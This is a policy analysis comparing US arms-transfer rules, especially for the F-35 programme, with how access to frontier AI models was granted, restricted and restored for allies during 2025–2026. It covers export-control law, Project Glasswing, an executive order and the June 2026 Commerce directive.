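# What arms transfers teach about sharing frontier AI models among allies

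## What does a supplier still control after it has shared a weapon or an AI model with an ally?

An arms transfer is the sale, lease or gift of weapons, parts, training or technical data to another state. A government that exports an advanced weapon usually limits what the buyer may do with it and who else may handle it, and the buyer relies on the supplier for spare parts and software for as long as the weapon stays in service. The United States, which accounts for more than 40 per cent of global arms transfers (Kausner, *Regulatory Friendly Fire*, 2026), has written these limits on use and handling into law and standard contracts.

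Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time. In 2026 the United States began to decide which foreigners may use them, most abruptly with a directive of 12 June that barred all foreign nationals from two models of the American developer Anthropic until 30 June. Arms sales give officials a long precedent for these choices, but how much it helps them depends on what the supplier still controls once the ally has the jet or the model.

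### Two routes for American weapons

Foreign governments buy American arms in two ways, both under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976. In a Foreign Military Sale, the US government sells the weapon from its own stocks or buys it from the manufacturer for the foreign government. In a Direct Commercial Sale, the foreign buyer signs a contract with the American company, which must obtain an export licence from the State Department. Buyers can get most items by either route, though the President may reserve some for government sales for technology or security reasons, according to the Defense Security Cooperation University, the Pentagon's school for officials who manage such sales.

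The commercial route is larger than the government one. The State Department authorised $226.8 billion of commercial exports in fiscal year 2025, 13 per cent more than the year before, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Transfer of Defense Articles* (2026). Defense Daily's *U.S. International Defense Sales Rose 4 Percent In Fiscal 2025* gives a total of $331.2 billion for both routes, which leaves about $104 billion for government sales. The commercial figure counts exports that companies have permission to make, some of which may never ship.

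A government sale begins with talks and a formal letter of request. An agency of the Defense Department then drafts the offer while other officials review whether the United States can safely release the technology. The State Department must approve the sale, and the administration must also notify Congress of large ones. It must generally give 30 days' notice for major defence equipment worth $14 million or more, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2026). The buyer receives a Letter of Offer and Acceptance only after these steps, and the sale takes effect when the buyer signs it and pays a deposit. In the last and longest phase, the agency places orders, ships the goods and arranges training. The Congressional Research Service's *Transfer of Defense Articles* (2025) describes each step.

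In a commercial sale, the company registers with the State Department, determines whether its product is on the US Munitions List (the list of items that count as defence articles) and applies for a licence. The department can approve the application, approve it with conditions, return it for correction or deny it. A licence normally lasts four years, and an agreement to provide services or technical data can last ten. Officials may later amend, suspend or revoke either. For some joint programmes, including the F-35 fighter, the State Department can replace case-by-case licences with one long-term authorisation under tight conditions.

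### What the buyer signs

Every government that buys weapons from the US government, whether a close ally or a new customer, accepts the same standard terms. *LOA Standard Terms and Conditions* (2024), a chapter of the university's textbook, reprints them with a commentary. The buyer may use the weapon only for listed purposes, chiefly internal security, legitimate self-defence and collective action consistent with the UN Charter, or for any purpose named in a defence agreement between the two countries. It must give the weapon substantially the same degree of protection as the US government would. It must also admit American inspectors on request and open its inventory records to them.

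The furthest-reaching terms cover onward transfer, which means passing an item, or access to it, to a third party. The buyer needs written American consent to give the item, or related training and information, to anyone who is not its own officer, employee or agent. It also needs consent to modify or copy the item, and the restriction on transfer extends to "replicas" and "derivatives". That wording was written for hardware, but it would suit AI rather well, since a customer who holds a model can copy it exactly or retrain it into something new.

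Once the buyer owns the weapon, its promises to the supplier still apply, but the United States can cancel the sale only until delivery. The United States may also build anti-tamper protection into components that contain critical technology, so a buyer who opens them up may not learn much. Beyond that, the supplier's control over a delivered weapon depends on the buyer's good faith and need for further support.

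Kausner reports that allies "chafe at the re-transfer restrictions" and worry about what the trade calls taint, the compliance burden that comes with putting an American part in a foreign-made system. He is an executive at the weapons company Anduril and acknowledges a commercial stake in reform, but he has also worked on arms exports at the State Department and the Pentagon. Washington has loosened the rules for Canada, Britain and Australia, so American companies can make many transfers to them without a licence. Embree and Fein (2026) note in *Four Defense Export Reforms for the United States* that Britain and Australia first had to pass export laws similar to the American one.

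### The F-35 and its software

The F-35 is a stealth fighter that Lockheed Martin builds in three versions: one for ordinary runways, one for short take-offs and vertical landings, and one for aircraft carriers. Twenty countries fly it or have ordered it. Lieutenant General Gregory Masiello (2026), who heads the programme, told a Senate subcommittee in his *Statement* that they are the United States, seven partner nations that share the cost of development, and twelve customers that buy through Foreign Military Sales. Lockheed Martin's *F-35 in Action* page lists more than 1,420 aircraft delivered. The company's *F-35 Lightning II Fast Facts* (2026), dated 1 September, gives 1,355. The planned fleets it lists add up to 2,456 aircraft for the United States and 1,166 for the other nineteen countries, ranging from 20 each for Greece and Singapore to 147 for Japan.

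The F-35 is the natural comparison with AI because it depends on software. It needs regular new releases of its operating software and current mission data files, which are its library of known radars, threats and targets. When the software is late, the aircraft may be of little use. *F-35 Sustainment* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that the share of time in which American F-35s could fly at least one of their missions fell from 67 per cent in fiscal year 2021 to 44 per cent in 2025. Air Force officials attributed the latest fall partly to new jets that arrived unfit for any mission because of software delays, and partly to scarce parts and corrosion. The Pentagon's testing office found that the programme delivered no new combat capability in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *F-35 Software Upgrades ‘Stagnated’ as Jets Fly Iran Missions* (2026).

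These delays affected American aircraft, and nobody was withholding anything from them. They show how much the jet depends on its suppliers even when everyone wants it to work. An ally relies on the same pool of spare parts, repair depots and training as every other participant, but has less say over the schedule. So an ally can own the aircraft outright and still depend on the programme for the parts, repairs and training that keep it useful.

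### How a frontier model reaches a foreign user

A model consists of its weights, the trained numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model on their own computers. A developer's control over a shared model therefore depends mostly on where the weights are.

With hosted access, the weights stay with the developer or its cloud provider. The user's software sends a request over a network, the model runs in the provider's data centre, and only the answer comes back. Most people and companies use frontier models this way. The provider can log requests and answers, although some business contracts restrict what it may keep. It can refuse certain requests, limit the volume of use, or switch to a new version without asking the customer. It can also set different limits for different customers on the same weights. Anthropic did this with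 the two models in the June directive. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with certain safeguards lifted, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig explains in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The provider can also end access immediately by closing an account or turning a model off for everyone.

The developer still has an incomplete view of who uses its model. Many customers build the model into their own products or reach it through another company's cloud service, so the developer may know which firm holds the account but nothing about the person using the model. In June, Greenberg Traurig advised its clients to trace every internal tool, sales platform and automated agent that might call the restricted models, because many companies would not know offhand which of their systems did.

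When a developer delivers a model's weights, the customer holds a copy on its own computers, for instance in a classified data centre with no internet connection. A defence ministry might insist on this so that no foreign company sees its questions. The developer then sees only what the customer chooses to report. It can improve the model by sending a new version, which the customer has to install. It can take the model back only if the customer complies with a contract or if the developer built in a technical lock, such as a licence that expires or encryption tied to particular chips. A capable state with full control of the machines might defeat such a lock, and it could also retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

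Giving an ally a model's weights to keep on its own premises looks the most like selling it a jet, but in some ways it leaves the supplier with less control. An air force cannot copy an F-35, and the aircraft soon stops flying without spare parts. Weights fit on a few storage drives and can be copied perfectly, and the model will keep working as well as it did on the first day for as long as the customer has chips and electricity.

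Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. They then cannot see who uses a model or how, and they cannot change or recall copies already downloaded. They may attach licence conditions, but they have little means of finding out who breaks them. Perhaps the only close equivalent in the arms trade would be publishing a weapon's blueprints.

### Is remote use an export?

The United States regulates exports of AI models mainly under its rules for dual-use items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department administers these rules through its Export Administration Regulations and its Commerce Control List, which is separate from the State Department's Munitions List. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use.

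AI models fit awkwardly into export-control categories. Under the international standards that most Western states follow, a model might count as software or as technology, according to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. Unless a control list names it, software is generally controlled only if it was specially designed or modified for a controlled item, and technology only if a controlled item requires it to reach its controlled performance. A general-purpose model usually meets neither test. Authorities can still intervene when they know that a model is going to a weapons programme, but a file sent over a network is far harder to detect than a physical shipment. Material in the public domain is generally exempt, so the controls don't cover most openly published model weights.

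In January 2025, the Commerce Department added the weights of the most advanced unpublished models to its export control list. The rule covered copies of the weights but not answers sent over a network. In May, before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule.

US law also treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Lawyers call this a deemed export. A firm in California that shows a French engineer a controlled manufacturing process may need the same licence as one that sends the plans to France.

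It is hard to say whether hosted access is an export in either sense. The user receives only the text the model produces, not its weights or source code. The Commerce Department advised in 2009 that a company does not export anything to a customer merely by renting out computing capacity, and a hosted model seems at first sight to be a similar service. Those who favour control can reply that capability is what matters, because a foreign user who can have a model find flaws in software has gained most of what the weights would give, wherever the computer is. A model's answer might also contain controlled technical information, and sending that abroad would be an export under the ordinary rules.

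The June directive took the broad view in practice. It applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, and Greenberg Traurig warned that companies might have to treat ordinary network calls to the models as exports. Arms law covers services as well as goods, so an American company needs approval to train foreign personnel or help them with a design, even when it transfers no hardware. If officials had placed frontier models on the Munitions List, remote use might have fitted the existing rules more easily, but a product with millions of civilian users would have come under rules written for weapons.

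The law is unsettled, but how much control a supplier keeps in practice is fairly clear, and it differs a good deal between the three cases that matter most for allies.

| Supplier's power | F-35 in an ally's hands | Delivered weights | Hosted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possession | Ally owns and keeps the aircraft | Ally holds a working copy | Developer or cloud provider keeps the weights |
| Seeing how the ally uses it | Inspections and records, with the ally's cooperation | Only what the ally reports | Requests and answers, unless a contract restricts logging |
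| Changing it | New software, data and parts, which the ally needs | New versions, which the ally may decline | At any time, without the ally's help |
| Preventing onward transfer | Consent rule; an aircraft is hard to hide | Consent rule; a copy is easy to hide | Account controls; use through other firms' products is harder to see |
| Withdrawing it | Can stop parts, updates and support; the aircraft stays | Contract, or a lock built in beforehand | Can close the account at once |

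## How have the strongest AI models been shared among allies so far?

Between January 2025 and October 2026, the United States went from ranking countries in a public rule to approving lists of individual organisations. Early on, American companies made most of the decisions about which foreigners could use their strongest models. In June 2026 the government began making some of those decisions, first by order and then by request. Allies received hosted access throughout this period.

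### The AI Diffusion Rule, 2025

In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It divided the world into three groups, mainly to decide who could import advanced AI chips. Companies from the United States and eighteen close partners faced few restrictions. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost nothing. Companies from the remaining countries, more than a hundred of them, could buy chips up to a national cap, or more if the US government approved them individually.

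The eighteen partners were Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. This ranking did not closely follow alliance membership. Ireland belongs to no military alliance and Taiwan has no defence treaty with the United States, while Poland, Greece and the Baltic states, all NATO members, were in the middle group. The middle group also included seven of the nineteen foreign countries that fly the F-35 or have ordered it: the Czech Republic, Greece, Israel, Poland, Romania, Singapore and Switzerland. The United States was willing to sell these governments a stealth fighter but wanted to limit the AI chips their companies could import.

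The rule applied the same ranking of countries to model weights. A company needed a licence to export the weights of an unpublished model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold that few if any models had reached at the time. Firms headquartered in the eighteen partner countries could generally receive these weights without a licence.

None of this took effect. The Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, arguing that the rule would have burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by putting them in a second tier. More than a year later the administration still relied on a policy of not enforcing it, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown. Officials therefore had no working rule about which allies could have which models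 when the question became urgent in April 2026.

### Anthropic and OpenAI choose their first users

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations its model Claude Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws in important software. The company kept the model from the public because it was unusually good at hacking. Anthropic (2026) named eleven launch partners, all of them American: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the hardware makers Nvidia, Apple, Cisco and Broadcom, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. About 50 organisations had access in the first weeks, and they found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*.

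European institutions were not given access to Mythos. *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) reported on 12 May that the European Commission had tried for weeks to get access and held four or five meetings with Anthropic, without success. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also had to wait. Large American banks could already search their systems with Mythos, while European banks, many of which run on ageing software, could not.

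It is unclear how much of this was Anthropic's own choice. The company picked the first partners, but Schaefer reports that the White House soon opposed any wider sharing on security grounds. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher quoted by Schaefer, offers the more ordinary explanation that Anthropic may have wanted only the best outside testers, with little risk of leaks and little bureaucracy. The EU's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models under the AI Act, was untested by that standard, while Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had a record. The White House's opposition and Anthropic's preferences could both be part of the explanation.

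OpenAI took a more open approach to Europe. In early May it offered GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of its model for security work, to the AI Office and to European governments and businesses, along with briefings from its engineers. George Osborne, the former British chancellor who runs the company's work with governments, said that AI laboratories "shouldn't be the sole arbiters of cyber safety". OpenAI still decided who got the model, and it had a commercial reason to be generous while its rival was refusing. But the Commission had a strong American cyber model by the middle of May, and still had it when the government cut off Anthropic's models a month later.

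The first large group of allied organisations entered Glasswing on 2 June, when Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations based in more than 15 countries. Most of these organisations supply critical infrastructure to other countries as well, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got access. According to Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, the Financial Times named fourteen of the countries: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. The list comes from one unnamed source, although The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Brings Its Most Powerful Mythos AI Model to India* names seven of the same countries. It is also incomplete, so Britain's absence may mean little.

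The Diffusion Rule had put both India and Switzerland in its middle group, but Anthropic was picking organisations whose software many other people depend on. A bank or a grid operator can meet that test whether or not its government is a close ally. This approach did not help governments that wanted the model for themselves. On 1 July, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier was still looking forward to "intensifying" talks with Anthropic about access, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*.

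### Executive Order 14409

On the same day as the Glasswing expansion, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set out how the government would work with developers before they released models with dangerous hacking abilities. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, a group of agencies led by the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage, had 60 days to design a classified test of these abilities and set the threshold above which a model would count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA would make the final decision on whether a model qualified.

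The same officials had to write a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a developer could ask the government whether a model it was building would be covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to anyone else, and work with the government to choose the "trusted partners" that would get the model next, before the public. The order sets no date for public release.

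The order also states that it does not authorise any mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. Ropes & Gray nevertheless warned that a voluntary scheme with wide participation could become an expected standard, and that a developer might not know in advance whether its model was covered, because the test is classified.

Allied governments have no part in these steps. For help with cyber defence, the order singles out federal agencies, state and local authorities, and operators of infrastructure such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. A British or Japanese organisation could perhaps become a trusted partner, but only if an American company and the American government both put it forward. Ropes & Gray also saw a difficulty for foreign developers, who would have to hand an unreleased model to another country's intelligence service to take part.

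### The directive of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners. On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company by letter, with immediate effect, to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the letter arrived at 5.21 p.m. Eastern time and gave no details of the security concern.

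Officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers on a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and that other models on the market could do the same things.

The Commerce Department used an is-informed letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The department can send one without changing its published rules or consulting anyone outside government. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not have to (S&P Global, 2026).

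Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets the department require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The second ground does not seem to fit a control on allies, because the regulation concerns particular countries and the letter applied to every foreign person in the world. The lawyers found no precedent for that scope.

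They also doubted that the department had any authority over remote use. The department had followed its 2009 advice on remote computing with similar opinions in 2011 and 2014, and a bill pending in Congress would give it the power that the letter seemed to assume. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the directive set aside.

The directive barred only foreigners, but Anthropic turned both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time and the letter gave it no time to build one. Any American company with foreign staff would have had the same problem, since the order also covered non-citizens working in American offices. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) allows that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose by making the order's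 consequences visible to Americans. But any large online service would have found such an order difficult to carry out in an evening.

The cut-off probably had a smaller effect on allies than The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* suggests. The article describes British hospitals, financial firms and researchers losing tools that they had built into their work, but Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few of them can have come to depend on it. Anthropic's older models also kept running throughout. The next cut-off could be more disruptive if it comes after a model has been in use for a year.

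Observers disagreed about the motive for the directive. In February, the administration had already ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company sought to keep them out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser on AI, said he could not tell whether the directive was a legal attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Others thought Anthropic had invited the directive by advertising how dangerous Mythos was. The government's treatment of OpenAI two weeks later suggests that the dispute with Anthropic was not the only reason.

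### Britain and the G7 ask for an exception

The British government spent the weekend of 13 and 14 June asking the White House to exempt the United Kingdom. A source close to Trump told *The Telegraph* that there was "zero chance" of it. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* adds that American officials expected any relaxation to apply globally rather than to Britain alone, and the German broadcaster DW later reported that the request had been rejected. Much of this coverage relies on unnamed sources, but it proved right, as no country received an exemption of its own. Britain received no special treatment even though its institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the model's release.

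G7 leaders met that week in Evian, France. At the opening dinner on 15 June, representatives of several members suggested to Lutnick a "trusted partners" scheme that would let allies use the most advanced American models, according to The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America's top AI models*. They argued that better tools would help allies defend themselves against China. Two days later, President Macron of France led a discussion of the idea with the other leaders and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reported. A White House official said only that there was "an open line of communication with our allies", according to The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies*.

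The talks were exploratory, produced no agreement and left open whether the trusted partners would be countries or companies. A scheme for countries would have revived something like the top group of the Diffusion Rule, and an allied government could have decided which of its agencies and firms used the models. A scheme for companies would have looked like Glasswing with Washington's approval added, and the allied government might have had no say. What followed in June was closer to the company version and applied only to American organisations.

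### The partial release and the withdrawal

On 26 June Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter, which removed Mythos 5's licence requirement for certain "trusted partners" listed in an annex. More than 100 American institutions qualified, including large companies and government agencies, according to *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026). The letter covered the foreign employees of the listed organisations and of Anthropic, but left the restriction on Fable 5 in place.

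As a result, a French engineer who worked for a listed American company could use Mythos 5, while France's cybersecurity agency could not. The restriction had at first depended on the user's nationality, but two weeks later it depended on their employer.

Four days later, on 30 June, the department withdrew the controls on both models in a letter seen by Reuters, according to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 returned only to the American organisations approved on 26 June, and according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company was still working with the government to extend access to more American and international Glasswing partners. Lifting the controls therefore did not give allied partners the access they had expected on 2 June.

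In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique in the Amazon report. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also stops harmless programming requests more often, and Fable 5 passes those to an older model. Testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong.

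Anthropic also made four commitments to the US government. It would give officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious bypasses, set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and work with other developers towards a common voluntary standard. Anthropic described these as a mixture of new proposals and work already under way, since it had been testing models with the government before release for nearly two years. It did not call them conditions of the withdrawal. Its announcement contained no similar promise to allied governments. Anthropic and US officials alone negotiated the safeguards under which allied users regained access to Fable 5.

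Axios noted two days after the withdrawal that the department could still restrict access again whenever it saw fit.

### GPT-5.6 and the approved lists

OpenAI planned an open launch of its GPT-5.6 models on 26 June, the day of the partial release of Mythos 5. After it showed the government the models and its plans, officials asked it to start with a small group of trusted partners instead. The company agreed and gave the government the participants' names. *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk-analysis firm RANE, goes further and says the federal government vetted the participants. OpenAI made clear that it disliked the arrangement and did not want it to become the long-term default.

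On 8 July the administration approved a broad launch by OpenAI, Axios reported. The delay lasted only twelve days and applied to Americans and foreigners alike, except for the chosen partners. The government sent no export-control letter, but OpenAI had just watched it shut down a competitor's newest models, so the company must have taken the government's request more seriously.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, makes this argument at length. The think tank firmly opposes the administration but accepts that another president might have acted the same way against Mythos. Its description fits GPT-5.6 quite well, since OpenAI wanted to release the model, waited at the government's request and went ahead once officials agreed. The administration can answer that OpenAI was free to refuse and that the executive order rules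 out compulsory licensing, but allies wait just as long whether the delay is voluntary or required.

On 17 July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the government now also had to approve the partner lists of Glasswing and of Daybreak, a similar restricted programme run by OpenAI (summarised in Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). The White House maintained that participation was voluntary. If CNBC's sources were right, the companies could no longer choose their partners alone, as they had since April, and an allied bank or power company now had to satisfy both the company and a foreign government. This would also help to explain why Anthropic was still coordinating with Washington over international partners when no export control was in force.

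By August, Anthropic had reorganised Glasswing into three levels of access, and security teams could apply for the one that suited their work. The original members moved to a level called Specialized Access. The levels include newer models such as Mythos 5.1. Applying is more predictable than waiting for an invitation, though an application may still depend on the US government's approval.

### The unpublished framework

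The order of 2 June required the government to finish its framework by 1 August. Constantin (2026) reported on 3 August, in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, that officials had met the deadline but had not disclosed the framework's contents, which companies had seen it or when it would come into use. The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

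As of 13 October, the White House had still not published it. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), outsiders could not establish which models it covers, who has access to it, or whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the think tank's article on licensing, so the two are not independent, but these questions are factual and the administration could settle them by publishing the text.

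The most important question for allies is whether the framework prevents sharing with foreign governments. If it does, bodies such as ENISA and Britain's institute can be denied access to a covered model even when its developer wants to grant it. If it does not, their access depends on each company's policy and on informal approval. In either case, an allied government has no document that tells it what access it can expect, whereas the buyer of an F-35 signs a contract whose standard terms are public.

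For everyday use, allies have largely regained the access they lost in June, since Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 both went on general release in July. Models with fewer safeguards, which matter most for cyber defence, are available only to individual organisations, which the US government reportedly approves. No G7 agreement or public ranking of countries governs the choice.

| User | Before 12 June 2026 | 12 to 30 June | From 1 July |
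|---|---|---|---|
| US agencies | Some evaluated Mythos Preview | Lost Fable 5 and Mythos 5; listed agencies regained Mythos 5 on 26 June | Fable 5; Mythos 5 for listed agencies; early access to covered models if the developer agrees |
| US firms | Most of the first 50 or so Glasswing partners, from 7 April | Lost both models; listed firms regained Mythos 5 on 26 June; a few organisations previewed GPT-5.6 | Fable 5; GPT-5.6 after 8 July; Mythos 5 for approved firms |
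| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute tested Fable 5's safeguards | Lost both models; exemption refused | Fable 5; GPT-5.6 after 8 July; wider Mythos 5 access under discussion with Washington |
| EU institutions | GPT-5.5-Cyber from May; no Mythos | Kept GPT-5.5-Cyber | Fable 5; Commission still seeking Mythos on 1 July |
| EU member states | Organisations in at least seven states invited to Glasswing on 2 June | Lost both models | Fable 5; GPT-5.6 after 8 July; wider Mythos 5 access under discussion |
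| Japan | Organisations invited to Glasswing on 2 June | Lost both models | As for EU member states |
| Australia | Organisations invited to Glasswing on 2 June | Lost both models | As for EU member states |
| Others | Organisations in Canada, India, New Zealand, South Korea and Switzerland invited on 2 June | Lost both models | As for EU member states |

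## How are F-35 buyers ranked, and would the same ranking suit AI models?

Since the Commerce Department dropped the Diffusion Rule, the United States has had no working public ranking of allies for access to AI models. The F-35 programme ranks its foreign participants, and the ranks began as a way to share costs. The Pentagon wanted allies to help pay for development and commit early to buying the jet, according to the Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF) Program*. The allies wanted an affordable stealth fighter, technical knowledge and work for their own firms.

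### What the partners paid for

Eight countries joined the development phase as partners, ranked in three levels by how much they paid. Israel and Singapore joined on looser terms, and other countries bought the aircraft later.

| Class | Countries | Contribution to development | What it brought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 partner | United Kingdom | $2 billion | Most say over requirements; staff throughout the programme office and a deputy at director level |
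| Level 2 partner | Italy, Netherlands | $1 billion and $800 million | Less say than Britain |
| Level 3 partner | Australia, Canada, Denmark, Norway, and Turkey until 2019 | $125 million to $175 million each | Least say of the partners |
| Security cooperation participant | Israel, Singapore | About $50 million each | A link to the programme without partner status |
| Later customer | Japan, South Korea, Belgium, Poland, Finland, Switzerland and others | None | Aircraft and support through government sales |

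A larger contribution also gave a country more access to the technology developed. Britain committed its $2 billion in 2001, about 8 per cent of the expected cost of the development phase, after paying $200 million towards the earlier design work. British officials helped choose between the competing designs. British needs also influenced the aircraft, since Britain and the US Marine Corps both wanted a short take-off jet to replace their ageing Harriers.

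In many arms deals the buyer receives offsets, which are contracts or investments that make up for spending the money abroad. The F-35 partners instead agreed that their firms would compete for contracts on best value, so paying more did not guarantee a share of the factory work. BAE Systems of Britain makes the rear fuselage, and Rolls-Royce makes the lift system for the vertical-landing version. Italy obtained a final assembly plant, which opened in 2013 to build Italian and Dutch aircraft.

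The three levels applied only to development. A later agreement on production, support and upgrades treats all partners alike and divides the shared costs according to how many aircraft each plans to buy. Partners also have a procedural advantage over other buyers, because Congress does not review partners' purchases. Partnership does not depend on buying the jet. Canada stayed in the programme after it abandoned a planned order for 65 in 2015.

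Later customers have less influence, but some have done rather well. Japan plans a larger fleet than any partner and assembles F-35s at a plant in Nagoya. South Korea had more difficulty when it asked for technology to help build its own fighter. The United States approved 21 technologies but refused four that came from the F-35.

Allies would be hard to rank this way for AI, because private investors and the developers themselves have paid for American frontier models. Allies do contribute in other ways. *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (Chicago Policy Review, 2026) points out that the Netherlands has ASML, whose machines print the most advanced chips, Taiwan has the chip manufacturer TSMC, and the Gulf states have capital and energy. Britain contributes testing, though its help with Fable 5's safeguards did not win it an exemption in June. Britain knew in 2001 what its $2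 billion for the F-35 would buy, but no comparable agreement sets out what access to models an ally gets for supplying chips or testing.

### Israel's privileges and the Saudi sale

Israel contributed less than any partner, but The Aviationist's *The F-35 ‘Kill Switch’* (2025) reports that it is the only country allowed to operate a fully independent system for its aircraft, a version called the F-35I Adir. Other foreign operators may not run independent tests outside the continental United States, and American security rules reserve certain functions for US citizens. Britain has to follow these rules too, although it contributed $2 billion and has a deputy director.

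A 2008 US law also requires the administration to determine that a proposed arms sale to any other Middle Eastern country will not harm Israel's "qualitative military edge". Chandler (2022), in *Israel's Qualitative Military Edge Versus Potential Technological Compromise*, explains that this means Israel must be able to defeat any credible conventional threat, from a state, a coalition or an armed group, with minimal damage and casualties, using superior weapons and intelligence systems in sufficient numbers. The administration must explain how the sale would change the regional balance, how Israel could respond, and what new equipment, training or assurances it might need. Chandler notes that no other ally, including Japan and South Korea, has such a strong guarantee.

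A sale to Saudi Arabia is now testing that guarantee. On 17 September 2026 the State Department approved selling the kingdom 48 F-35s, with 49 engines, spare parts and other equipment, for an estimated $24.3 billion, according to Defense News' *US clears way for $24.3 billion fighter jet sale to Saudi Arabia* (2026). Israel has 50 F-35s and is the only country in the region that flies them. Israel did not oppose the sale but asked Washington to make it conditional on Saudi Arabia normalizing relations with Israel, as Axios' *U.S. will sell Saudi Arabia advanced F-35 fighter jets, Trump says* (2025) reported. Washington says the sale will not alter the regional military balance, according to Ynet's *US approves potential $24.3 billion sale of 48 F-35s to Saudi Arabia* (2026). That is hard to accept at face value, because the sale would end Israel's monopoly and create a fleet of nearly the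 same size.

The Pentagon has warned in its own assessments that Saudi Arabia's military ties with China and its use of Chinese telecoms equipment could expose the F-35's sensitive systems, according to Ynet's *US intelligence fears China could access F-35 technology in $24B Saudi deal* (2026).

Congress had about 30 days from the notification to object, and it was still reviewing the sale when AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf states, published *Would the F-35 Address Saudi Arabia's Air Defense Gaps?* on 9 October. AGSI thinks Congress is unlikely to block the sale, because opponents would need two-thirds of both houses to override a presidential veto. Congress could still restrict the sale through ordinary legislation at any time before delivery.

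The United Arab Emirates reached this stage but never received the aircraft. It had established relations with Israel, which probably helped its request, and the Biden administration told Congress in 2021 that the sale would go ahead. The United States and the Emirates then disagreed over the Emirates' ties with China and over safeguards for the technology, and the Emirates suspended the talks.

A promise to preserve one ally's edge would be hard to keep with AI. Officials can compare the radar or range of two fighters, but a general-purpose model might improve a neighbour's intelligence analysis, cyber defence and military planning at once. Officials would also have to repeat the comparison every few months as new models came out.

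### Turkey's removal

Turkey was one of the original partners and is a NATO ally. The United States removed it from the programme in July 2019 after it acquired the S-400, a Russian air defence system. American officials feared that Russia could use the S-400 to gather intelligence on the F-35's stealth.

Removing Turkey was expensive for both sides. Turkish firms had expected to make parts worth $5 billion to $6 billion over 20 years, and Turkey was to host the main engine overhaul centre for European F-35s. Norway and the Netherlands took over the engine work. American officials put the cost of moving the parts contracts at $500 million to $600 million. By December 2019 the programme had found new suppliers for every part, but about 15 parts were not yet being made fast enough, so it kept accepting Turkish parts through the fourteenth production lot. Congress ordered the US Air Force to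 take the jets meant for Turkey.

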